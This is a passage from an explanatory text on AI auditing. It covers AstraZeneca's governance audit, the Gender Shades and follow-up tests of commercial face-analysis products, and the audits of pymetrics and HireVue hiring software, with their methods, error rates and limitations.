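An auditor of AI governance needs to know which systems the governance covers. At AstraZeneca, this question took up what Mökander and colleagues call "countless meetings". Internal audit staff worried that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to well-established methods. One manager objected, "We are not doing any AI projects," and explained that the work was large-scale analysis using statistical techniques long standard in the industry.

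The company avoided the dispute by describing what a system does instead of defining precisely what AI is. The playbook lists capabilities that bring a system under the principles and gives examples of what is in and out of scope. A t-test, a standard way of checking whether two averages really differ, is out of scope when an analyst runs it on data. An automated statistical test is in scope if it informs decisions that affect people, such as which arm of a clinical trial a patient joins. Under that rule, the manager's objection is not enough to exclude a system, because even a decades-old technique can help decide what treatment someone gets.

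Staff then classify each system in scope as low, medium or high risk, based on what harm it could do to people or the company and how far it makes decisions without human judgement.

Examples like these help an employee who already has a particular system in mind, but an inventory still requires each manager to recognise and report the systems in their own area. A manager who believes the team does no AI work will report none. Because there was no inventory, the auditors relied on the business areas to pick the projects for the in-depth reviews.

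That weakens any conclusion about the company as a whole. Suppose auditors draw ten projects at random from a complete list and find that three lack a risk assessment. They can then estimate, very roughly, that three in ten projects across the company lack one. If managers choose the ten, the auditors can draw conclusions only about those ten, because managers may offer the projects with the tidiest files. Mökander and Floridi do not report that anyone did this, but the auditors had no full list to check the selection against.

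### Different risks, hidden data and staff who had not heard

People in different business areas also disagreed about what counts as a risk. Many people in research and development work with patients or patient data, and they tended to think of harm to patients. Employees on the commercial side, who mostly use analytics software to sell, tended to think of money and contracts. Some people who thought about patients still had a narrow view. One interviewee said of colleagues with years in data protection, "When they hear 'AI ethics', they immediately think of privacy breaches."

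These differences matter because the risk class determines how much scrutiny a system gets. If two departments used the same software, one might class it as high risk and send it to the resolution board, while the other classed it as low risk and carried on. The researchers give inconsistent advice on this. In the first article, they recommend uniform procedures for checking compliance with laws and regulations, and local ones for open-ended questions about risk. In the second, Mökander and colleagues point out that laws vary too much between countries for uniform compliance audits to always be feasible, and they recommend harmonised risk audits that leave managers room to justify local choices. Under either approach, departments would need a common scale for harm to people to make their risk classes comparable.

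Purchased systems left a bigger gap in the audit. To check the commitment on inclusive datasets, the auditors asked how teams had collected, cleaned and processed their training data. Teams that had trained their own systems could answer, but neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could see all the data behind systems from outside vendors. When asked about one such system, the employee who had questioned what the audit had to do with AI replied, "I have tried to get access to the same data but without success." The auditors would have to ask the external partner.

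Mökander and Floridi warn that managers could outsource the riskiest work if rules are strict for in-house projects but weak for suppliers. They recommend adding ethical criteria to purchasing procedures and to contracts with research partners. A contract could, for example, require a supplier to document its training data.

AstraZeneca could also have run a purchased system on its own records, without the supplier's help, and compared the error rates for different groups of patients. That would not have revealed what was in the training data, but it could have exposed harm caused by poor data. The blind spot therefore resulted partly from the decision not to do technical tests.

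After publishing its principles, the company spent about a year spreading them through the business, but parts of the organisation were still unaware of the compliance document when the auditors arrived. Mökander and Floridi attributed this to limited attention, since employees hear about one governance initiative after another. They found that communication worked best when senior executives backed it and when it explained how the rules affected people's daily tasks. Audits based on interviews are a good way to discover such gaps in awareness, provided that the auditors also talk to people outside the governance team.

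### What paperwork can prove

A governance audit can establish much more about how people run a project than about what the software does. The claims in this table are illustrations based on AstraZeneca's principles, not findings of the audit.

| Claim | What a governance auditor can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk projects go to the resolution board | The board's records for the projects under review | Whether other high-risk projects went there, if no inventory exists |
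| The team uses inclusive data | How the team chose the data and who approved it | Whether the data leaves out some patients |
| A human oversees the system | Who has the job, and whether that person knows it | Whether that person catches the system's mistakes |
| The system works equally well for women and men | Whether the team has tested this and kept the results | Whether a fresh test would give the same results |

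Gaps in the second column are still worth finding. If nobody at a company can say who oversees a system, an auditor can tell that something is wrong without testing the model. Good answers are weaker evidence, because a team can follow every procedure and still build a system that fails for some patients.

Mökander and Floridi accept that audits of this kind are "fundamentally unable" to verify the effects that self-learning systems may have over time. Without testing a system, an auditor also can't verify how it behaves today, even if it never learns anything new.

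### Two thousand hours

The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. That works out at

2,000 / 14 ≈ 143 hours a week

or between three and four people working full time at 40 hours a week. In practice many employees gave part of their time to find documents and answer questions. Mökander and colleagues specify that these were the hours of AstraZeneca's own staff and that the auditor's fee came on top. They publish neither the fee nor the hours the auditors worked, so the total cost was higher by an unknown amount. All this paid for what Mökander and Floridi describe as a relatively light-touch audit.

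Creating the rules and procedures that the auditors would later examine took more time than the audit itself. About four full-time staff worked on AI governance in 2020 and 2021. If they did so for the whole of both years, at roughly 1,700 hours a year each, they put in about 13,600 hours, nearly seven times as many as the audit took. This excludes the time of the executives and other employees they consulted.

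Mökander and Floridi argue that such costs can be worthwhile, because fixing a software bug during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it during design. The comparison doesn't fit this audit very well, because the auditors did not look for bugs and nobody has shown that the audit led any team to fix a system earlier.

### What changed, and what lasted

The clearest effect came before the auditors started. Managers who knew an audit was coming talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas had a reason to develop procedures they could show the auditors. Some employees thought this went too far. One said they had to remind the team that they were doing the work "to do the right thing" and not because of the audit. Another said that the AI ethics and governance team "pushed me to think about my project in different ways", though this team was part of AstraZeneca,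 not the outside audit firm.

A deadline probably sped things up, but AstraZeneca had already committed itself to the principles, and the European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021, so the business areas would presumably have built some procedures anyway. Mökander and Floridi had no similar, unaudited company to compare it with. They also aimed only to describe the difficulties, and did not try to measure any effect on how AI systems behave. Their study contains no example of a model that a team changed or withdrew because of the audit.

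Later accounts show which arrangements survived, but they come mostly from AstraZeneca's own staff and can't establish that the audit was the reason. Gülen (2022), in *Ethical AI*, reports on a talk that Wale Alimi, the company's lead for AI governance, gave six months after the audit. By then an inventory was one of the four foundations of the company's approach, though Alimi did not say how complete it was. The advisory service was busy, and the company had a global AI standard. Before a high-risk project went into use, its lead scientist or project manager had to certify that it met the ethical requirements. This makes one person answerable, but that person may also be the keenest to see the project launched. Purchased systems remained a problem. Alimi said "I wouldn't say we are there yet" about showing that they lived up to the company's principles.

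The decentralised structure was still in place in 2025. In CDO Magazine's *Should AI Governance Stand on Its Own?* (2025), the company's chief data officer, Brian Dummann, says that business leaders choose their own AI projects while a central data office sets standards. AstraZeneca had put AI governance inside its existing data governance rather than create another committee. Mökander and Floridi also recommend this approach, because staff tend to resent duplicate procedures. Dummann adds that the company is "still evolving how we manage risk and approvals".

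Dummann explains in CDO Magazine's *Inside AstraZeneca's AI Strategy* (2025) that the company is merging separate privacy, security and AI reviews into one assessment, and that processes which once took weeks or months now need to take hours or days. A single form should spare employees a lot of repetition. But a few hours is hardly enough to test a high-risk system, so the process relies on the first assessment to identify the cases that need longer. Dummann says that expert teams will concentrate on those.

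The company has also widened its governance and trained more people. According to OECD's *Oliver Patel*, a profile of the company's enterprise AI governance lead, his team's policies cover both the AI that AstraZeneca buys and the AI it builds. That closes a gap in the rules, but suppliers may still refuse to show their training data. The AI Summit London's *AstraZeneca's AI Upskilling Revolution* (2025), a conference talk announcement, reports that more than 12,000 employees, roughly 15% of the workforce, chose to take an AI accreditation programme. The programme teaches AI skills, so the figure is at best indirect evidence that more people now know the principles.

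AstraZeneca now also uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. *How AstraZeneca governs agentic AI at enterprise scale*, an undated page from the software vendor Domino, reports that more than ten are in production and describes logging all their actions as essential. Complete logs would let a future auditor compare what a system did with what it should do according to its documents, which the auditors in 2021 did not attempt.

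## Researchers test commercial face-analysis products without the makers' help

The Copenhagen panel could not find out how often the software failed for callers with an accent, and AstraZeneca's auditors did not test any software. A few years earlier, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) had shown in *Gender Shades* how outsiders could measure such failures group by group. Without the makers' help, they tested three commercial products that classify people in photographs as men or women. This was a third-party audit with access to outputs only.

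According to MIT News, Joy Buolamwini submitted photos of herself to commercial face-analysis programs while she was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In several cases the programs did not detect a face, and when they did, they consistently got her gender wrong.

### 1,270 members of parliament

To calculate an error rate for each group, an auditor needs photographs whose correct labels are known, with enough people in every group. The existing collections didn't meet these requirements. One that a US government agency released in 2015 contained 500 people, 22 of whom (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

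Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection of photographs, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their governments publish the portraits, their parliaments have many women, and their populations are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The sitters face the camera in good light, which makes the portraits easy to analyse, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

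The researchers sorted people by skin type instead of race, since racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. Three people labelled the portraits on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types, and a dermatologist made the final decision. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The labellers judged gender from names, titles and appearance. They used only two gender labels because the products did, so the test could not show how the products treated people who are neither men nor women.

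The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company whose service is called Face++. Each company offered its product through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send a photo to the company's servers and get an answer back. In April and May 2017, the researchers submitted the portraits as any app developer could have. This kind of audit tests the model directly, without a finished app that could affect the results, and doesn't require the company's cooperation. But the researchers could not see the companies' training data, and the companies' documentation did not describe it.

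### How a good average hides a bad result

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women.

| Error rate, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could have advertised its product as almost 94% accurate. That figure is an average of the four groups, weighted by their share of the photographs. In the order of the table, the overall error rate is

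0.213 × 20.8% + 0.250 × 6.0% + 0.233 × 1.7% + 0.303 × 0.0% ≈ 6.3%

The product got about 80 portraits wrong, and about 56 of them showed darker-skinned women, who made up only a fifth of the benchmark. The average would have looked even better on a less balanced collection. With the same error rates but the mix of people in the US government's collection, it would have been

0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% ≈ 2.2%

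The product looks better in the second calculation only because fewer darker-skinned women are included, so their errors have little effect on the overall figure. The photographs in the government's collection are harder to analyze, so the real figure would have differed. The rate for darker-skinned women is itself an average. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US Congress that error rates reached 47% for women with some of the darkest skin types, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

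Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 portraits were consistent and included people with lighter and darker skin. On these portraits, Microsoft's product made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. Only about 27 of the portraits showed lighter-skinned women, so the lack of errors in that group is weak evidence by itself. But the other two products also did worst on darker-skinned women.

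The test could not establish why the software misclassified darker-skinned women more often. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that skin colour itself might not be responsible, because it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM altered the skin colour in photographs and concluded that skin type was not driving the gap. They also cropped out the hair and found that it didn't explain the gap either, though lip and eye makeup strongly predicted that software would label a face female. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) points out that hair length and skin tone go together so closely among the parliamentarians in the benchmark that researchers can't use the portraits to separate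 their effects. Darker-skinned women whom the software takes for men get the same poor service whatever the cause, but a company would need to know the cause to choose the right repair.

### Seven weeks' notice

On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent the paper to the three companies with all company names removed. They followed a custom from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a response and then publishes whether or not the maker has fixed it. The notice gave the companies time to check the method and prepare a fix. The *New York Times* reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented them at a conference two weeks later.

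IBM responded first. *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* (O'Brien, 2019) quotes IBM's chief scientist for research, Ruchir Puri, as saying he answered Buolamwini's email "pretty much right away". IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, and Buolamwini presented its updated results alongside her own. Microsoft took 189 days and announced that it had changed its training data and testing. Megvii released a new version one day after Microsoft but said little about the audit, at least in English.

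### The same test again

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the new versions on 21 August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies the first audit had not named: Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition service to police forces, and Kairos, a small face-recognition firm. Because the portraits were already labelled, they could test all five products in one day.

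| Product | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |

The named companies had reduced their errors most for the group with the worst results, and no group's results had become much worse. IBM's product still misclassified one darker-skinned woman in six. These figures leave out photographs in which a product found no face, the failure that had prompted Buolamwini's project.

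IBM had published a much lower figure, 3.46%, from its own version of the test. It had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors counted every answer. Leaving out uncertain answers can make a product look fairer than it is. In 2017 IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold would have left more of those women without an answer.

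Raji and Buolamwini needed Amazon and Kairos as a comparison because face-analysis software was improving anyway, and the companies named in the earlier audit might have released better versions without it. Amazon and Kairos were in the same market during the same months, so if general progress explained the improvement, their products should have been about as good as the named companies' new versions. Instead, Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was close to what IBM's and Face++'s had been 15 months earlier.

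This makes the two companies a rough comparison group. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse starting point. The researchers also did not pick them at random. They chose Kairos because its chief executive had publicly responded to the first audit, so it too had been warned. Companies also differ in money, staff and data, which could account for some of the gap.

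The named companies may also have tuned their products to this particular test. The researchers had not given anyone the benchmark, but the paper explained how to assemble it from portraits on government websites. A product tuned to formal portraits of parliamentarians may still fail on a blurred holiday photo.

Still, IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, so the audit very probably sped up at least some of the work.

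### Amazon's objections

Amazon publicly criticized the follow-up the day after it became public. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran the AI business at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, called the research misleading. He argued that the researchers had confused facial analysis, which guesses traits such as gender or whether someone is smiling, with facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about the press.

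Amazon had a point about the wording. The 2018 *New York Times* headline said "facial recognition", and the follow-up paper used the same term for the products it tested. An error rate for guessing gender doesn't measure how often police software identifies the wrong person. But Amazon also sold the gender feature, so it was fair to measure that feature's error rate. Buolamwini also replied that a company with bias in one face product has reason to check the others.

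Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced better evidence about recognition by testing 189 algorithms directly. When the algorithms judged whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. These results are a poor guide to Rekognition, because Amazon had explained that outsiders could not download its product for this kind of test.

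Wood also objected that the researchers had not stated a confidence threshold, and said Amazon recommended 99% when police use recognition to look for suspects. But a spokesperson for the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a Rekognition customer, said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Another official there told O'Brien that any bias in the software did not carry over into police decisions, because a human made the final choice. That person, though, chooses among faces the software has picked from about 350,000 mugshots.

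The complaint that the researchers had used an outdated version is true but unfair, because Amazon didn't update the service until November 2018, three months after the test. Buolamwini asked how many customers had switched to the new version, a question that Amazon, unlike auditors, could have answered.

Finally, Amazon reported two tests of its own. In the first, it ran gender classification on more than 12,000 images of people from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference between the groups. In the second, it compared parliamentarians' photographs with a million other faces and got no false matches at the 99% threshold. The first test sorted people by ethnicity, so it could have missed a problem with darker skin within a group, and Buolamwini pointed out that nobody outside Amazon could inspect the images. The second used a high threshold, which reduces false matches but increases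 missed ones, and Amazon gave no figure for missed matches. Amazon also wrote that it could not reproduce the researchers' results and that they had not taken up its offers to collaborate. Both sides could easily have settled the dispute by running the old and new versions of the software on the same photographs and publishing every answer with its confidence score.

In April 2019, 26 researchers defended the audit in an open letter and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reports that they included Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at AWS.

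### Repairing a model and restricting its use

Buolamwini made the same distinction in her testimony to Congress in May 2019, when she asked for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition. Some of her examples were errors, such as the case of an American student who received death threats after the software wrongly identified her as a suspect in the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka. Other cases would be troubling even with perfect software. In Brooklyn, 134 tenants opposed a landlord's plan to install face recognition at the entrances to their buildings, which would have required them to scan their faces to get home, however accurate the system was. The tenants also wanted to know how well it worked on people like them, since more than 90% of residents were people of colour.

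Better accuracy can make a use more harmful. For example, software that works equally well on everyone would help a police force identify all the people at a demonstration. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted that governments could abuse the technology but told journalists that a ban on all government use "clearly goes too far". He gave the search for missing children in Delhi as an example of a good use, though local reports and the city's High Court have questioned how well that project worked. People still have to decide which uses they will accept, though error rates can inform that decision, for instance by showing who would bear the mistakes.

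The companies began to restrict use of their products in June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd led to mass protests in the United States. IBM left the facial-recognition market and shut down its API. Amazon announced a pause of at least a year in police use of Rekognition. Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to police until a federal law regulated it. Civil-rights groups and politicians had cited the audits as evidence, but the timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause. San Francisco had already banned its own agencies from using the technology in May 2019.

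Microsoft later dropped the gender feature altogether. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a 2023 page by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, quotes the company's decision to stop offering a general-purpose system that "purports to infer" gender, age or emotional states. Gender classification was the feature Microsoft had repaired best, with an overall error rate of half a percent in the 2018 test. Withdrawing it makes sense only if accuracy was not the sole problem.

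Attempts to fix face software can also do harm. In 2019, IBM released a collection of a million images to make such software less dependent on pictures of white men. It took the images from the photo site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to have their faces used this way. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn in *Saving Face* that audits of face software can also hurt the people they are meant to protect, partly because they involve sensitive data.

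The original benchmark has a similar problem. The Algorithmic Justice League stopped distributing its portraits because the EU's data-protection law now covers many of them, and released the products' 2017 outputs instead. Researchers can use the outputs to recheck the old error rates, but they can't test a newer product on the official photographs.

Some researchers have since turned to software that creates faces. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measures gender and skin-tone bias in image generators from Google and OpenAI and cites the two earlier audits as models. These measurements are harder to interpret because an invented picture of "a doctor" has no correct gender or skin tone, whereas a parliamentarian's portrait has a label that the software can get wrong. The auditors must therefore first decide what mix of people the pictures ought to show.

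## Two hiring-software companies invite outside auditors

*Gender Shades* tested face-analysis products without permission and without access to their inner workings. In 2020 two American companies that sell software for screening job applicants gave auditors inside access. Pymetrics gave a university team its source code, and HireVue let a consultancy read internal documents and interview staff. Each company hired its own auditors, so both audits were second-party under the labels used earlier.

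### How pymetrics screens applicants

Applicants to a pymetrics client play twelve online games adapted from psychological studies. Pymetrics says the games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, so nobody wins or loses. As Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, pymetrics builds a separate model for each job. Between 50 and 100 of the client's best employees in that job play the games, and a program learns how their play differs from that of other people in pymetrics's database. Applicants who play like the best employees get high scores. Those who score in the bottom half usually get the label "not recommended".

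If a client's best employees are mostly white men, the model may learn to favour people who play like white men. To guard against this, pymetrics tests each model on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players who have stated their gender and ethnicity. It says it releases a model only if the results satisfy the four-fifths guideline, which US agencies use to spot possible discrimination in hiring.

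### The four-fifths guideline

The guideline dates from 1978 and sets a minimum of 0.8 for the impact ratio, the measure used in the supermarket example. A lower ratio suggests adverse impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral procedure puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass a screening test. The impact ratio for women is

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

which is below 0.8. If two more women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the test would have met the guideline.

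In groups this small, the gap could be due to chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore combine the ratio with a test of statistical significance. The test divides the gap between the two rates by the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.48

Here 0.35 is the pass rate for men and women together. A gap is statistically significant only if z is at least 1.96, so this one is not. With the same pass rates among 200 men and 200 women, z would be about 2.1 and the gap would be significant, although the impact ratio would still be 0.75.

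A gap that fails both tests can justify an investigation but does not prove that the employer broke the law. The guideline's future is uncertain because a 2025 executive order by President Trump put the legal theory behind it under scrutiny.

The ratio only compares pass rates. An employer who drew names from a hat would score close to 1, but the draw would be useless for finding people who can do the job. The ratio can also hide unfairness to people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose an employer screens 50 people in each of four groups and passes 10 Black men, 30 white men, 30 Black women and 10 white women. Men and women both pass at a rate of 40%, and so do Black and white applicants, so the ratios for sex and race are both 1. But Black men and white women pass at a third of the rate of the other two groups.

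### What $104,465 bought

Northeastern University in Boston signed a contract with pymetrics in March 2020. The company agreed to pay the university $104,465 in three instalments for about four months of work, and supplied the computing power. The computer scientist Christo Wilson led a team of four.

Wilson and colleagues considered working for free, since payment would raise fair doubts about their objectivity. They decided that free audits would set a bad precedent, because few people could afford to do them and graduate students would end up working unpaid. They took the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before delivering their findings, so the company could not make payment depend on a good result.

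Under the contract, pymetrics could read any publication 30 days before the team submitted it, have trade secrets removed, start fixing faults and have its fixes recorded in the text. It could not edit the findings or stop the team from publishing them. If it shared the final report, it had to share all of it, unedited. Wilson also had to promise not to take a job with a competitor. Wilson has published the contract, the budget, this promise and the final report on a web page called *Algorithm Audits*. The published report omits a section on how the company trains its models.

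The company had much more influence over the questions. Before the audit, the auditors agreed not to challenge the four-fifths guideline or the choice of groups, and not to examine combinations of groups, such as Black men. pymetrics was curious about these combinations, but a company that accepts a less accurate model to meet a standard the regulations do not set could face a legal dispute. That risk is a reason to be cautious about changing a model, but the auditors could have measured the combinations without changing anything. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance because, as computer scientists, they felt unqualified to judge.

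The auditors received eight notebooks, files that combine code with its results. One was the blank template that pymetrics staff use to build a model, and the other seven came from finished projects. The company drew five of those at random from the previous six months and added one in which the client had wanted extensive changes to the fairness test. The last came with its full data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They later watched an employee build and release a model, which helped confirm that they had seen the code pymetrics really used. They still had to trust that the company had chosen the five at random.

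The auditors kept their methods secret from pymetrics as far as they could, but the contract had already described one test, in which they would train models on groups that were all or almost all white men.

### Five questions and a pass

The auditors first read the code and found that it calculated the impact ratio as the company's documents described, for women, men and five racial or ethnic categories. They then found that the models did not use gender or ethnicity to score applicants, and that the training data contained no obvious stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

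For the third question, the auditors acted as a dishonest client who wants a biased model. Such a client might supply only white men as examples of good employees, or have one person play the games 50 times and pass the results off as those of 50 people. The auditors manipulated the data in ways like these, but every path through the code still led to the fairness test, and the program stopped if it found no model that passed.

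The fourth question was whether an employee could release an untested model, and technically one could. The software did not stop a data scientist from skipping the fairness test and uploading the model, and the release system did not repeat the test. Instead, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable protection. In their final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues write that technical barriers would be extremely difficult to build because people do so much of the work by hand. But the release system could presumably have recalculated the impact ratios of every model it received.

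The last question concerned hidden assumptions in the data, and the team found a weakness in how pymetrics handled missing measurements. About a quarter of the 10,786 people in the reference group lacked at least one measurement, for instance because they had skipped part of a game, and Black players tended to have more gaps. pymetrics filled each gap with the median, the middle value for all players, which can misrepresent a group whose members play differently from the rest. When the auditors deleted known values, filled the gaps by seven methods and compared the results with the originals, the median was the least accurate.

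They then retested the finished model on data with more accurately filled gaps. It still satisfied the guideline at the cut-offs pymetrics used, so the weakness, though real, had not changed the result for this model.

The two accounts of the audit differ on whether pymetrics could have done better. The auditors' own report describes an alternative model that was the fairest overall but recognised fewer of the client's strong employees (68% instead of 75%). It suggests that another method of filling gaps might be the best choice, with similar fairness and slightly better recognition. In the 2021 paper, which four pymetrics employees co-wrote, the same team says it found no alternative that outperformed the original on fairness or prediction, and leaves out the figures "for brevity". Wilson and colleagues say that the company's staff did not materially alter the results. The difference is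 small, but someone who reads only the paper would not learn that a fairer model might have been possible.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had "passed the audit", within the limits they had set. They could not determine whether the reference group resembled the people who apply for a particular job. They urged the company to publish its evidence that the games measure what they are supposed to. Neither the report nor the paper records any change that pymetrics made because of the audit.

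### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues later obtained pymetrics' recommendations on about 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all jobs together, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, the group with the highest rate. The impact ratio is

0.525 / 0.583 ≈ 0.90

which meets the guideline. But US guidance applies to each job separately, and in a pooled figure a job that passes few Black applicants can cancel out one that passes many. When Bommasani and colleagues examined the jobs one by one, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to these jobs. If the software had recommended them at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward.

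These results are consistent with the 2020 audit. The Northeastern team had checked how pymetrics tested a model on a reference group before release, and the people who apply for a particular job may play the games differently from that group. The company said it also rechecked models in use and replaced any that failed, but the audit did not cover those later checks. The new data include models from before the audit, and most applicants did not state their race, so the figures can't be used to judge how well the process worked after 2020. They are enough to show that a pass in 2020 was poor evidence about how applicants for a given job would fare.

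*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) is more favourable and treats the audit's answers to every question as a sign of accountability. That is fair for the questions the audit asked, but pymetrics had helped decide which ones to leave out. Even the larger study could not determine whether the models picked people who were good at their jobs.

### HireVue's audit by conversation

HireVue, based in Utah, sells software for recording and assessing job interviews. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*. In April and May 2020, ORCAA examined a ready-made assessment for early-career candidates. The software used candidates' recorded answers and their performance in games to score them on eight qualities, including communication and problem solving. In the case audited, the highest scorers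 went on to an in-person interview, the lowest scorers were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls the firm's method an "extended conversation". After reading HireVue's documents, the auditors asked people with a stake in the software how it could fail and what that would mean for them. They spoke to HireVue's data scientists, psychologists and lawyers, as well as a client and a fairness researcher. They also consulted two organisations representing minority candidates and one representing neuro-atypical candidates, such as autistic people.

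ORCAA then put these groups and their concerns into a grid, the Ethical Matrix, and discussed with HireVue which concerns were most pressing. They judged each concern by whether it could defeat the software's purpose or be a "dealbreaker" for one of the groups. HireVue drew up a list of steps for each priority.

Of the 20 steps the report lists, HireVue had begun or finished six before the audit and had completed four since. Another five were in progress and five were only planned. The finished steps included clearer instructions and free practice tests for students. The planned steps included a survey to find out whether some groups are less willing to take such assessments. ORCAA took HireVue's word for the status of every step and did not check it.

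One completed repair is questionable. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score, mostly because they contained too little speech. An analysis prompted by the audit found that videos from some ethnic groups were set aside more often, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then let the software score them too. This closed the gap in human review rates. But a candidate who says little may be better off being scored by a human, and ORCAA gives no figures on whether these candidates passed more or less often after the change.

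The auditors also flagged accents, the problem the Copenhagen panel had raised about emergency calls. HireVue had compared native and non-native English speakers but had not yet looked at regional accents. ORCAA does not report what the comparison found.

ORCAA's main conclusion was that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The evidence in the report is thin. The report explains how HireVue tests for adverse impact but gives no pass rates for any group. ORCAA also states that the software accurately predicts the scores that trained human reviewers would give. If those reviewers favour confident speakers over capable workers, software that accurately predicts their scores will too. In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, the policy researcher Alex Engler points out that ORCAA neither analysed HireVue's data independently nor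 tested its models directly. HireVue (2021) also published a separate October 2020 audit by a specialist in workplace psychology, which covers evidence on fairness and test bias.

### "Representative" or not

In a press release on 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted the audit's favourable conclusion and described the audited assessment as "a representative use case", but ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA had encouraged the company to choose a difficult case because it would raise harder questions. It had also excluded assessments built for a single client, which may predict results such as sales. Passing a difficult case is weak evidence that easier ones would pass, but a model that predicts sales can go wrong in ways that an audit of communication scores would not reveal.

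Critics accused HireVue of a publicity stunt. The company replied that it had been transparent because it had made the report public, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). The press release did mention that the audit concerned an assessment for early-career candidates. But VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that readers had to sign a legal agreement, which Engler calls a nondisclosure agreement, to see the eight-page report. That requirement makes it harder for a journalist to quote the passage that contradicts the press release. By April 2022 the full reports could be downloaded from HireVue's website, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

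### Who ended the face analysis?

Some of HireVue's older models had also scored candidates' facial movements. The company publicised the audit and its decision to drop this feature together, so a reader could easily conclude that the auditors had prompted the decision. Zuloaga's *Industry leadership* (2021), a post on the company's website, mentioned both in its subtitle, and Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) did so in its headline.

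ORCAA's audit could not have prompted HireVue to drop visual analysis. HireVue says it removed the feature from new assessments in early 2020, before ORCAA started work, and ORCAA's report also records that the phase-out "began before audit". The company says it made the change because software had become so much better at analysing language that the images no longer added much.

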